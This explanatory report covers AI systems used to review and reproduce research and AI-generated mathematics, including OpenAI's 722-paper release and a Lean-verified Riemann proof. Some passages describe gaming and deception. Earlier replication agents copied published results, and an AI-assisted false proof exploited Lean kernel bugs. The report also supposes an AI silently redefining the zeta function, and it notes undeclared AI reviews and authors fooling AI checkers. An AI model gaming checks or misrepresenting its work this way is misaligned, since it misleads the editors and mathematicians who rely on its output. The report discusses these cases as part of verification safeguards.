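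The cap made no visible difference to total submissions in its first month. October's 42,152 submissions were a record, 4% more than September's, compared with average monthly growth of about 5% since March. The cap was never likely to cut the total much. In mathematics, Nee and colleagues found that only 0.5% of authors put their names to ten or more papers between January and August 2026, when the cap would have allowed sixteen, though other fields may have more prolific authors. A better test of the cap is whether support tickets and delays fall.

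Of the four restrictions, the cap also affects newcomers least, because they rarely have three papers to post in a month. The endorsement rule is much harder on them. The 16-year-old who helped to solve problems in combinatorics that November would have to find an established author to vouch for them before posting a first paper on arXiv. Authors on arXiv who cited invented references had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than comparable authors, which is some reason to check newcomers more closely, but an endorsement mostly shows whom a person knows.

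Two of the restrictions, on review articles and on banned authors, save arXiv's moderators time by requiring peer review first. The papers then go to journals, whose editors already have to ask four or five people to get one review.

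## AI systems as reviewers and replicators

An editor who has to ask four or five people to get one review could use an AI system instead. These systems now search manuscripts for errors and rerun published analyses, often for a few dollars a paper. If they do this well, checking can speed up along with writing, and there is much less reason to worry about a verification bottleneck.

### How a machine reads a manuscript

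The simplest form of AI review is to give a language model the whole paper and ask what is wrong with it. This finds some errors, but the model tends to accept complicated mathematical claims without working through them, and it may run out of room to reason before finishing a long proof. Asking many times finds more errors but also produces more complaints to check. If each attempt lists ten possible problems and has a 10% chance of including the fatal error, someone has to read a hundred complaints from ten attempts to find, on average, one that identifies it.

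*Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler et al., 2026) describes the Paper Assistant Tool (PAT), which spreads its effort more carefully. One AI agent divides the paper under review into segments by theme and decides how much computing each gets, so a dense proof gets more than an introduction. Other agents each examine one segment closely, with the full paper for reference. A last agent merges their reports, removes duplicates and uses Google search to catch any papers or theorems that the other agents invented. PAT lists errors and suggests improvements, but it doesn't score or rank papers.

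Jayaram and colleagues tested PAT on SPOT, a collection of papers with verified mistakes that led to corrections or retractions. They kept the 26 mathematics and computer science papers with a faulty equation or proof, which contained 29 such errors in total. PAT found 26 of the errors (89.7%), while a single request to the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 16 (55.2%). In one paper, the model accepted a false claim about Banach spaces when given a single request, while PAT built a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem.

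The test included only 29 errors, so PAT's true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 96%. Every paper in the test was known to be wrong, so it doesn't measure how often PAT wrongly flags a correct one. That rate matters a great deal when most papers are sound. Suppose 50 papers in 1,000 have a fatal error and a tool catches 45 of them. If it also flags 20% of the 950 sound papers, it raises 190 false alarms, and only about 19% of the flagged papers have a fatal error. If it flags 2% of the sound papers, it raises 19 false alarms, and that share rises to about 70%.

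The closest figure to a false-alarm rate comes from a survey of authors who tried earlier versions of PAT before submitting to two computer science conferences, STOC and ICML. Only 55.8% of the STOC respondents and 64.8% of the ICML respondents said its feedback was mostly or entirely grounded in fact. Authors often complained that it wrongly called a proof or argument incorrect. Even so, more than 90% of each group said they would use it again. This makes sense because authors know their own papers and can dismiss a silly objection quickly, which would be harder for an editor.

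About 12% of the STOC authors said PAT had found a gap in their theory that took more than an hour to fix. Among ICML authors whose papers contained theory, the figure was 35%, according to Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues in *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*. The satisfaction figures deserve less trust because one account of the ICML survey puts the share of authors who found the feedback very or mostly helpful at 91%, and the other puts it at 73%.

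### How good the best checkers are now

The best system in the original 2025 SPOT study scored 21.1%. *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (Zong and Zhang, 2026) still cites that study as evidence that automated checkers miss many serious errors. The score is badly out of date, but the jump from 21% to 90% exaggerates the progress because Google's graders accepted any logically equivalent description of an error, while the original study gave credit only when a report closely matched the recorded description.

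Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, tracked AI models on a single benchmark of errors in policy evaluations, such as studies of whether a tax or training scheme worked. The best models caught about 30% of the errors in early 2025 and about five in six by February 2026. In July 2026 one model reached 99%. The cost of catching half of the errors fell by a factor of about 90 in a year.

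The 99% detection rate comes from papers with one error each. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott also used an earlier model to measure what share of the reported problems were real, so the system with the 99% rate may not be equally good at avoiding false alarms.

AI models seem to catch problems that human referees miss, even in papers that have passed some of the toughest peer review in economics. Cowen (2026), in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*, quotes an investigation by *The Economist* and Refine, a company that checks research. They ran several AI models over 100 random papers that the top five economics journals had accepted in 2026, and had a person look over the serious findings. They found 4,158 issues, or about 42 per paper, and one paper in ten had at least one grave error.

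*The Economist* also reports that when Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott ran an AI checker on 1,000 papers their own project had produced with AI, it found errors in every paper and at least one severe error in 842 of them. The two exercises used different methods, so the gap between 10% and 84% is only a rough guide to how much worse the AI papers were.

Researchers still disagree about which part of the work to give to AI. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* suggested that AI should search for errors and experts should rule on them. But Alexis Akira Toda found nearly the reverse in an experiment on economic theory papers, mentioned in Cowen's excerpt. AI made it easier to check a suspected flaw but could not reliably replace the human judgment that located it.

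In a cryptography case, by contrast, a model found a fatal flaw in a preprint that claimed a major breakthrough. Woodruff, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini*, had the model review the preprint, check its own review for invented problems, and then revise the review. The preprint's definition required a property to hold perfectly, but its construction guaranteed the property only statistically. The first human readers had missed this. The case shows that a model can sometimes find a subtle flaw, but not how often the method works.

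### Trials at conferences

AAAI, a large AI conference, received about twice as many submissions for 2026 as for 2025. It added an AI review to all 22,977 papers that reached full review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that producing these reviews took less than a day and cost under $1 a paper. The system assessed each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in turn, with tools for running code and searching the web, then criticised and revised its own draft. The reviews were clearly labelled as AI-generated and gave no score, and each paper also had at least two human reviews.

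Authors and committee members returned 5,834 questionnaires, each about one review. On a scale from −2 to 2, they rated the AI reviews higher on six of nine criteria. The biggest difference, 0.67 points, was in identifying technical errors. They also thought the AI reviews contained more technical errors and more nitpicking. In written comments, the most common complaint was that the AI could not judge a paper's novelty and importance. In Ma's terms, the AI helped most with validity and least with novelty and significance.

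These ratings come from people who chose to answer. Authors supplied 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews, so comparing simple averages means comparing different groups of people as well as different reviews. Biswas and colleagues found that authors preferred the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did.

A firmer test used 783 errors that an AI had planted in papers from the previous year's conference. The AAAI system caught 64% of them, compared with 43% for a single request to a model. The system caught 76% of the correctness errors but only 45% of the errors about significance.

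None of this shows that AAAI accepted better papers. Every paper got an AI review, so there was no comparison group, and only 13.8% of committee members said the AI review had changed their view of a paper.

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial in 2025 at ICLR, another AI conference, in which an AI agent commented on reviews instead of papers. The organisers chose at random which reviews would get feedback, and the agent posted comments on more than 20,000 of them, an hour after each was submitted. Reviewers could revise their review or ignore the comments, and about 27% of those who received feedback made revisions. Because the feedback was assigned at random, the trial is good evidence that AI feedback changes what reviewers write. It is harder to measure whether reviewers then judge papers more accurately, because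 there is no established set of correct decisions to compare theirs with.

NeurIPS designed an experiment for 2026 that partly avoids this problem. Some reviewers use an AI system with minimal guidance and others with more structured guidance, and senior committee members assess the reviews without knowing which kind they are reading.

### Rerunning published analyses

To check a paper based on data, a reviewer often has to redo the analysis. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial to test how well teams do this with and without AI. They assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams and gave each team seven hours with a social science paper, its data and its code. Teams without AI reproduced the chosen results 94% of the time, compared with 91% for teams that used ChatGPT as an assistant and 37% for teams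 that let ChatGPT lead. The teams without AI also found more major coding errors than the AI-assisted teams.

That trial took place between February and November 2024, so its results are weak evidence of what AI can do now. Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) used a much newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*. For each of 180 studies, they gave the model the paper, the data and a claim to test, but no code, so it had to write its own analysis. It did this five times per study, at no more than $5 an attempt. In the 169 studies where it produced a usable estimate, it reached the original paper's conclusion 80% of the time, though it closely matched the size of the effect in only 24%.

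Human analysts had already reanalysed 82 of those studies in a project that took 507 people several years. The AI agreed with the paper's conclusion 95% of the time on these 82 studies, and the humans agreed 83% of the time.

A higher score is not necessarily better here, because a checker that agreed with every paper would score 100% and be useless. The AI's estimates of effect sizes correlated at 0.46 with the published ones but only 0.11 with those of the human analysts. Holtdirk and colleagues suggest that the AI may have used a narrower approach, closer to the paper's own, while the humans were free to choose any defensible method. Giving the AI only the abstract made little difference, but the claim it had to test already included the paper's conclusion.

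*Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 48 economics and political science papers that people had already reproduced. Agents in earlier versions had copied the published results, so this time they were given only the data, a description of the methods and empty tables to fill in. For the three best systems, 85% to 91% of the estimated effects had the same sign as in the paper, compared with the 68% that would have matched by guessing "positive" every time. The best system also used the most computing and cost the most.

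Many of the mismatches seem to come from papers that give too little detail. One paper didn't specify which number in the data stood for Democrats, so one agent guessed 100 and another guessed 200, which was right. However, an AI system made these diagnoses, and human auditors confirmed only 33 of the 49 they examined. If the diagnoses are broadly correct, journals could use such agents to check before publication whether a paper explains its methods well enough for others to repeat them.

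*An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) describes the largest exercise. The system worked through the data and code for 4,452 articles in five economics journals and flagged discrepancies in 3,460 (78%) of the articles or their appendices. A discrepancy can be as small as a misprint in an appendix table, so this doesn't mean that 78% of the articles are wrong. The system also wrote extensions to 923 articles, and someone will have to check those extensions.

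Rerunning a study has become much cheaper. Brodeur and colleagues put human verification at hundreds of dollars per study, while five attempts at Holtdirk and colleagues' limit would cost at most $25. *AI-Assisted Computational Reproducibility on the FABRIC Testbed* (2026) reports three case studies in networking, molecular simulation and genomics that cost about $34 in AI fees and, by its own estimate, cut researchers' effort to between a quarter and a sixth. In the genomics case, the AI could reproduce only the well-organised stages unaided and needed an expert to explain the rest, so tidier files would have helped more than a better model.

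### What a rerun leaves unchecked

All these exercises except part of Holtdirk and colleagues' study start from the original data, so they don't test whether the data are real or the study was well designed. If a researcher invented the records of 500 patients but analyzed them correctly, an AI system could rerun the analysis and match every number in the paper. Similarly, if a hospital gave a new drug only to its healthier patients, rerunning the code would show those patients doing better, even if the drug had no effect.

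The formulaic health papers from the previous section would also pass, because rerunning the analysis on the same survey would produce the same chance connection. Testing whether the connection is real requires replication, which here means surveying new people. Most of the psychology findings that researchers tried to replicate in 2015 failed, but rerunning the analyses on the original data would probably have made those studies look much more reliable. For some of their studies, Holtdirk and colleagues had only replication data, and the AI recovered the published effects less often in those.

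Zong and Zhang propose labeling every check by how deep it went. The lowest of their eight levels is a note on whether a paper is relevant, and the highest is evidence that people have used the result successfully. Running the authors' code ranks below recreating the analysis, which ranks below testing the claim with new evidence. Such labels would stop a journal from presenting a $25 rerun of a study's code as proof that a drug works.

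### Undeclared and lenient reviews

Many AI reviews, unlike AAAI's, carry no label. Jayaram and colleagues cite an analysis by the AI-detection company Pangram that classified 21% of the reviews at ICLR 2026 as fully AI-generated, despite the conference's rules. Detectors make mistakes, so the true share may differ. An undeclared AI review does more harm than a labelled one of the same quality, because the editor counts it as the opinion of an independent expert who has read the paper.

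Editors who ask an AI for a verdict may also find it too generous. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) describes a study in which six OpenAI models reviewed 137 manuscripts from a 2017 computational linguistics conference. Four of the models accepted nearly all of them, so their verdicts couldn't help an editor choose. The other two, o3 and GPT-5, accepted about two-thirds, while the conference accepted less than a quarter of its submissions. The comparison with the conference is fair only if the 137 manuscripts were typical of everything submitted. An editor could also tell a model how many papers there is room for.

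Human verdicts are a weak standard too. When NeurIPS sent some of its 2021 submissions to two separate committees, the committees disagreed about 23% of the papers, compared with the 35% expected if they had picked papers at random.

In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) examined more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews to see whether AI-assisted reviews are more favourable to AI-assisted papers. The data initially seemed to show this pattern, but it could arise without favouritism if AI-assisted reviews are lenient towards weak papers in general and weak papers are more likely to be AI-assisted.

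Authors can also try to deceive an AI reviewer, and Ananya (2026) reports in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* that this is easy. Even without any trick, an author with access to the same checker can keep rewording a weak paper until the objections stop. Holtdirk and colleagues worry that authors will focus on passing the automated check and neglect the underlying analysis.

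### When two checkers miss the same error

A second AI system could catch what the first one misses, but only if the two have different weaknesses. Take 100 papers that each have a fatal error, and two checkers that each miss 20 of them. If their misses are unrelated, the second checker also misses a fifth of the 20 that got past the first, and only 4 errors survive. If it has mostly the same blind spots and misses four-fifths of those 20, then 16 survive. The general formula is

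share that both miss = m² + ρ·m(1 − m)

where m is the share that each checker misses and ρ is the correlation between their misses. The table uses m = 0.2.

| Correlation (ρ) | Errors that both miss, out of 100 | Errors caught only because of the second checker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 8 |
| 0.75 | 16 | 4 |
| 1 | 20 | 0 |

If a human referee replaces the second AI and misses half of all errors, but independently of the first AI, the referee will catch 10 of the 20 errors the first AI missed. A second AI that misses only a fifth of all errors would catch fewer of those 20 if the correlation between the two AIs' misses is above about 0.38. So it can make sense to keep human referees even after machines have become much better at finding errors.

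The AAAI survey suggests that people and machines miss different things. Among committee members, 47% said the AI review raised concerns that a human would have had trouble catching, and 49% said it overlooked points that a human would probably have caught. These are opinions about single reviews, so they don't give a value for ρ. Zong and Zhang would give less weight to a check that shares models, code or laboratories with earlier checks.

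If authors run an AI tool before they submit and fix everything it finds, the remaining errors are mostly ones it can't detect. An editor then learns very little when the journal runs the same tool and gets a clean report. Science still benefits, because the authors have fixed many errors. The journal would learn more from a different model or a person, although running the same model again can sometimes be useful. In Kohler and colleagues' tests, 25% to 32% of estimates changed substantially when the same agent repeated a job.

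### Reading the reports

Somebody also has to read what the checker finds. A survey of 1,000 desk workers and 400 executives by the software company Foxit gives a rough idea of how long checking AI output takes in office work. Slashdot reports that the executives estimated AI saved them 4.6 hours a week but that they spent about 4 hours and 20 minutes checking its output, a net gain of 16 minutes. The desk workers had a net loss of 14 minutes. These are self-reported estimates and don't cover scientific reviewing, so they show only that checking can use up most of the time AI saves.

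People may also check AI output less carefully than they should. *Managing Verification Debt* cites a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which those with more confidence in AI reported putting less effort into critical thinking. People with more confidence in their own ability to do the task reported putting in more, according to *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026). If the same is true of referees, the best person to read an AI's report on a proof is someone who could have checked the proof without it, and journals are already short of such people.

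## Mathematics: hundreds of results in a day and a proof nobody has read

Mathematics shows what happens when AI produces results quickly and checking is quick too, because a proof written in Lean doesn't have to wait for a referee. On 6 October 2026, for example, OpenAI released hundreds of results, and on 20 November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude.

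### From a proof to a textbook

*Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Tao, 2026) is an essay based on a lecture at that July's International Congress of Mathematicians. In it, Tao asks what would go wrong if mathematicians pursued only the simplest goal, solving as many open problems as possible. Many of the solutions would be false, so somebody has to verify them. A verified proof might be unreadable, so somebody has to write it up clearly. Even a clear paper adds little if other mathematicians ignore it, so they have to digest it, which for Tao includes refereeing it and using its ideas in their own work. Finally, the result needs a place in the theory of its field, where students will learn it, often with a better proof than the original.

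Work on a proof has five stages: generating it, verifying it, writing it up, digesting it and fitting it into the theory. Tao expects AI to speed up the early stages far more than the late ones, leaving a backlog of proofs between them that he calls "proof indigestion".

AI was already good at generating proofs by then. In First Proof, a controlled test that Tao cites, mathematicians contributed ten research problems whose solutions they knew but had never posted online. Four AI systems, using models that were publicly available in May 2026, tried the problems, and expert referees passed at least one solution for seven of the ten. Each problem took tens to hundreds of dollars of computing. Verification had already fallen behind in places. A website that collects the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems held dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of them probably correct, but a substantial number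 remained unchecked because no expert had volunteered.

### What OpenAI released

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* credits the October results to an unreleased internal model but gives no totals. Other people's counts of the results in OpenAI's online repository differ mainly because they counted different things. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the 722 papers into 372 groups, each of which can contain several papers. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the results closest to computer science and logic, lists 73 papers in its 40 groups on theoretical computer science.

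Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) add in *On mass-produced math* that the papers fully solve 63% of the 372 problems and settle special cases of another 27%. The table gives these shares as numbers of problems and includes two figures on formal proofs.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| About 4,000 | Problems OpenAI gave the model |
| 372 | Problems on which it released results |
| About 234 | Problems solved in full |
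| About 100 | Problems solved in special cases |
| 722 | Papers |
| 290 | Theorems with some Lean code |
| About 252 | Theorems whose Lean code states the paper's main result |

The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) reports more than 350 findings, which is consistent with the 372. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Quanta Magazine counted 377. The extra five may come from OpenAI's revisions to the repository after the release.

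The model therefore produced something worth releasing on about 9% of the problems and solved about 6% in full. That is an impressive result for problems that people had failed to solve, and it was cheap. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI says the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues put very roughly at $100 to $1,000.

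One paper proves that five colours are not enough to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. The result that most surprised number theorists concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spaced. The zeros that matter all lie in the strip of the complex plane with real part between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is that their real parts are all 1/2. Before October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in thin, narrowing slivers at the edges of the strip. The model proved that none of these zeros has a real part above 7/8 or, by symmetry, below 1/8.

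This greatly improved our knowledge of the primes. Mathematicians use a formula to estimate how many primes are below a number x. The new result limits the formula's error to roughly x^(7/8), while the Riemann hypothesis would limit it to roughly x^(1/2). For x = 10^24, these limits are about 10^21 and 10^12, ignoring smaller factors. The number theorist Frank Calegari, whom Leech and colleagues quote, wrote that nobody had imagined proving such a result without proving the Riemann hypothesis too.

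### How much of the release has anyone checked?

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who leads a project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, examined the papers' Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his project's blog, reports that around 45% of the 722 papers came with Lean code. The code sometimes proves less than the paper does. theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, quotes Buzzard's finding that in around 38 of 290 cases the code does not even state the paper's main theorem, and believes the code for a paper on the homotopy hypothesis is another example. Paper 194 proves a conjecture in commutative algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. Buzzard notes that OpenAI never said the code covered everything.

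His two figures don't quite match, since 45% of 722 is about 325. One piece of Lean code may accompany more than one paper. If the 290 theorems correspond to 290 papers, about 35% of the papers have Lean code that states their main result. Leech and colleagues' earlier figure of 42% with a complete formal proof looks too high. By mid-November, nobody had systematically run the further tests that Buzzard recommends for AI-generated code.

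The other papers depend on human readers or AI reviewers. OpenAI withdrew three papers within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code. By 10 October, 14 more papers had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for frontier research. These 17 papers are 2.4% of the release, counting only the errors people had found in four days.

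The withdrawals show how one mistake can spread when results depend on each other. The release also includes a 62-page proof resolving a famous question, Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers, by showing that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof relies on two new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote. An error in either could leave the larger result without a proof. This is close to unexamined uptake, although the model that produced the results was also the first to rely on them.

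If a referee needed 40 hours for each of the roughly 430 papers without Lean code, checking them all would take about 17,000 hours, or nine or ten years for one person working full time. A group of 430 specialists could split the work at a week each, which mathematicians could manage once but probably not every month. OpenAI has promised to add more formal proofs as it gets them, which would reduce the load.

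### What mathematicians have made of it

Some experts recognised their own ideas in the results almost at once. Roman Sauer, one of the mathematicians who contributed to Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), had developed a trick that replaces one kind of geometric space with an object from the study of dynamical systems. Two papers that used it, one by Sauer and Sabine Braun and one by Hannah Alpert, turned up in the solutions to problems 207 and 335, two problems that Sauer thought could hardly be further apart. Sauer already had much of the understanding he needed, because his expertise let him see what the model had borrowed and why it worked. Someone from another field might need months to understand as much.

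The result on the zeta function also attracted quick attention. Leech and colleagues describe its main contribution as a new sieve (a technique for counting numbers by filtering out others) and a way to combine two existing methods. Someone outside OpenAI repeated the formal check, and a follow-up paper had already appeared. Four other papers in OpenAI's release cite the result, but those citations are weak evidence of whether people are absorbing it.

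Six weeks later, a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis made the bound obsolete. The methods may still be valuable, but anyone who had spent those weeks working out the bound's consequences for the primes had to start again with a stronger theorem. If this happens often, mathematicians will have less reason to study a new result carefully before they know whether it will last.

OpenAI could have made the papers easier to learn from. Tao argues that authors help others digest a proof by describing their false starts and what gave them the idea, but OpenAI released summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. It has also promised to help more directly by funding workshops and conferences on understanding major results from AI, much as the Japanese government once paid for translations.

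### How the Lean community checked the Riemann proof

Alpöge's proof came in 175,187 files containing about 17 million lines of Lean. It covers the Riemann hypothesis and its generalisation to Dirichlet L-functions, a larger family of functions. There was no paper, though *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) mentions a four-page note. Torres reports that Alpöge explained the lack of a paper by saying that written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages.

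Nobody could read that much in a day, and nobody needed to, because Lean checks proofs by computer. It turns a proof into a very long series of elementary steps and passes them to a program called the kernel, which checks that each step follows the rules of logic. Users have to trust the kernel and check that the final theorem is the one they wanted, but they do not have to trust Alpöge or Claude. Eight days earlier, Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any AI-generated proof in Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered each of them on 21 November.

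Buzzard first asks whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intend. It may not, because formal languages have conventions that people forget. In Lean, for instance, dividing by zero gives zero, so a careless statement about fractions can be trivially true or false in a case its author never considered. This question was already settled for the Riemann hypothesis, because the statement was part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts in both Lean and number theory had vetted it.

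Next, someone has to confirm that the code compiles, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors. Dozens of people reported that it did, and they all obtained the same exported proof. One of them, the mathematician Michael Rubinstein, describes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) running the check on servers at the University of Waterloo and finding that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Checking the axioms matters because a Lean file can contain a gap in a proof or an extra assumption, which a reader could easily miss among 17 million lines.

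The third question is whether the code proves the stated theorem. An AI system could redefine the zeta function somewhere in its files, so that a line reading "Riemann hypothesis" was about something easier. To rule this out, the community wrote a separate file that contained only the official statement and used nothing but Mathlib. Two independent tools compared that statement with the theorem Alpöge had proved, and both found them identical.

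The proof could still have exploited a bug in the kernel. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reports that in July 2026 an AI-assisted false proof got past Lean's kernel and an outdated version of an independent checker by using two unrelated bugs, both since fixed. The community therefore ran the Riemann proof through several checkers written by different people in different programming languages. They used an exported file that contained only the proof, so that any malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

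Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false theorem, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that Claude wrote con-leche and proved it consistent under close human supervision. Claude therefore wrote one of the programs that checked its own Riemann proof, but Lean's official kernel had checked con-leche's consistency proof, and checkers that Claude did not write also accepted the Riemann proof. The checkers' agreement is strong evidence, because a false proof would have had to exploit a different bug in each of them.

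The community took about a day to state that it had full confidence in the proof, and there is no good reason to doubt it. The same weekend, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same generalised hypothesis, written without AI. This proof was being checked without Lean, and according to Torres, the number theorist Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to identify problems in it.

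The Riemann hypothesis was also an unusually easy case, because its statement is short and uses definitions that experts had already checked. A theorem about a newly invented object needs new definitions, and an expert has to confirm that each one matches the idea behind it. When Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had yet done this for OpenAI's formal statements. Experts still have to check such theorems when there is a formal proof, but they may need to read only one page instead of a hundred.

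### What people can explain so far

In August, Tao warned that mathematicians might soon face a verified proof of a major result that nobody understood well enough to explain. The Riemann proof came three months later. The day it was released, Tao compared three AI-assisted results by how digested they were, as Torres reports. One was a readable proof about the equations for an ideal fluid. Another, about real fluids, was readable but incomplete, and people could not verify it. The Riemann proof, which existed only in Lean, had completed a different stage, since people could verify it but not read it.

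Alpöge is better placed than anyone else to explain the proof, because he guided Claude through months of repeated attempts and presumably understands much of the strategy. Other mathematicians will find it hard to catch up. Filippo Nuccio, a number theorist quoted in Quanta Magazine, said that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Few individuals know all of that, so a group of specialists will probably have to divide the work.

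Rubinstein has made a start with a guide in the style of traditional number theory, written with help from Claude and two other AI systems. The first version, dated the day after the release, had 164 pages, and the second, a day later, had 265. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from two estimates, which it proves, and a main inequality, which puts an upper limit on a weighted sum over powers of primes. It reduces this inequality to 13 hypotheses stated in conventional terms, none of which it proves outright, and records where it relies on the Lean code. A reader can learn how the proof ends and what would have to be true for it to work, but has to trust the computer for the hardest part.

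On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines. At 50 lines to a page, that is about 1,500 pages, compared with 340,000 for the original. Rubinstein reports that six kernels accepted it the next day. A longer edition, of about 300,000 lines, is meant to be easier to read.

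So most of the original's length had little to do with the theorem's difficulty. This is encouraging, because specialists can study 1,500 pages. But shortening code is a different job from finding the ideas in it, and the compact edition is presumably harder to follow line by line than the readable one. Scott Aaronson expected distilling the ideas to take years. The rewriting took five days, so his estimate may be too pessimistic, at least if AI systems turn out to explain proofs as well as they shorten them.

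### When the paper and the code don't match

A paper and the formal proof attached to it may contain different arguments, in which case the paper does not explain the proof that the computer checked. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that this happened with a result OpenAI had announced before the October release. The result is that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can "blow up", meaning roughly that some quantity in the flow becomes infinite after a finite time. An AI system had translated the written proof into Lean, but the Lean code did not match it.

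As a simpler example, suppose a paper tries to prove that the first n odd numbers always add up to n², using a diagram that contains a mistake. An AI system has to translate the paper into Lean. It cannot make the faulty step work, so it proves the theorem by a different, valid method. Lean accepts the code, and the theorem is true. But a student who reads the paper will learn a bad argument, and may well trust it more because they think a computer checked it.

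Bastounis and colleagues distinguish two tasks that people often confuse. In the first, an AI is given a correct formal statement and must find any proof of it that Lean accepts. In the second, it must faithfully translate a whole written text into Lean, including each definition and each step. Only the second would confirm that the written proof is right, and it is much harder. They prove that no computer program can do it for every text, because ordinary mathematical language is ambiguous and working out the intended meaning can be harder than any problem a computer can solve.

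That theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't show how often AI mistranslates an ordinary paper. Human mathematicians can't resolve every ambiguity either, but they usually manage by using context or asking the author. The examples of actual mistranslations are better evidence of a practical problem, though they don't give a rate. The mismatch does not show that the Navier–Stokes theorem is false. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists a Navier–Stokes blow-up result among theorems that have formal proofs.

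The problem mostly affects the later stages, where people learn from the written proof and reuse its techniques. An OpenAI paper may have a true main theorem and a faulty explanation of it, and the Lean code won't reveal the fault. Torres points out that Alpöge's proof avoided the problem by having no written version. The problem will arise as people write guides to that proof, so they have good reason to say, as Rubinstein does, which steps they took from the code and which they proved themselves.

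Formalisation can help people understand a proof when they do it carefully. According to a presentation by Lean (2026), Peter Scholze, a leading number theorist, still had small doubts about one of his own proofs. A team led by Johan Commelin verified the proof in Lean with only minor corrections, and simplified it, without fully understanding it. They used Lean to guide them through an argument that was hard to hold in mind all at once. However, Scholze could already explain the theorem, so the team had an author they could ask.

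AI now formalises proofs much faster but less tidily. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Claude agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, in 13 million lines of code. Buzzard, who had a five-year grant to do the same, compiled the code and said that we learn nothing about mathematics from it. The theorem had been known since the 1990s, and his project was partly meant to produce definitions that others could build on. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large effort to formalise the subject but fear that rushing it would do lasting damage.

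### Earlier computer proofs

People have argued about proofs too long to read since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map. They reduced the problem to more than a thousand arrangements of countries and checked each one by computer. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that greengrocers' pyramids are the densest way to stack equal spheres. His proof also relied on long computer calculations, and after several years the referees said only that they were 99% certain it was right. Mathematicians completed formal proofs of the four-colour theorem in 2005 and the Kepler conjecture in 2014.

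Verification was the slow stage in those cases, taking 29 years for one theorem and 16 for the other, whereas the Riemann proof passed in a day. But the mathematicians who wrote the earlier proofs understood their strategy and could teach it. The only obstacle was that there were too many cases for a human reader to check. With the Riemann proof, a computer has settled whether the proof is correct, which used to cause the most doubt, but mathematicians still have to find out what the strategy is.

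At the other extreme, some results are easy to digest because they consist of a single object. The Jacobian conjecture was that a function built from polynomials always has an inverse of the same kind if a certain quantity, calculated from its derivatives, is a nonzero constant. A single function that meets this condition but gives the same output for two different inputs is enough to refute it, and anybody with the right software can check both facts. Tao digested a counterexample in July 2026, a quick success compared with the Riemann proof.

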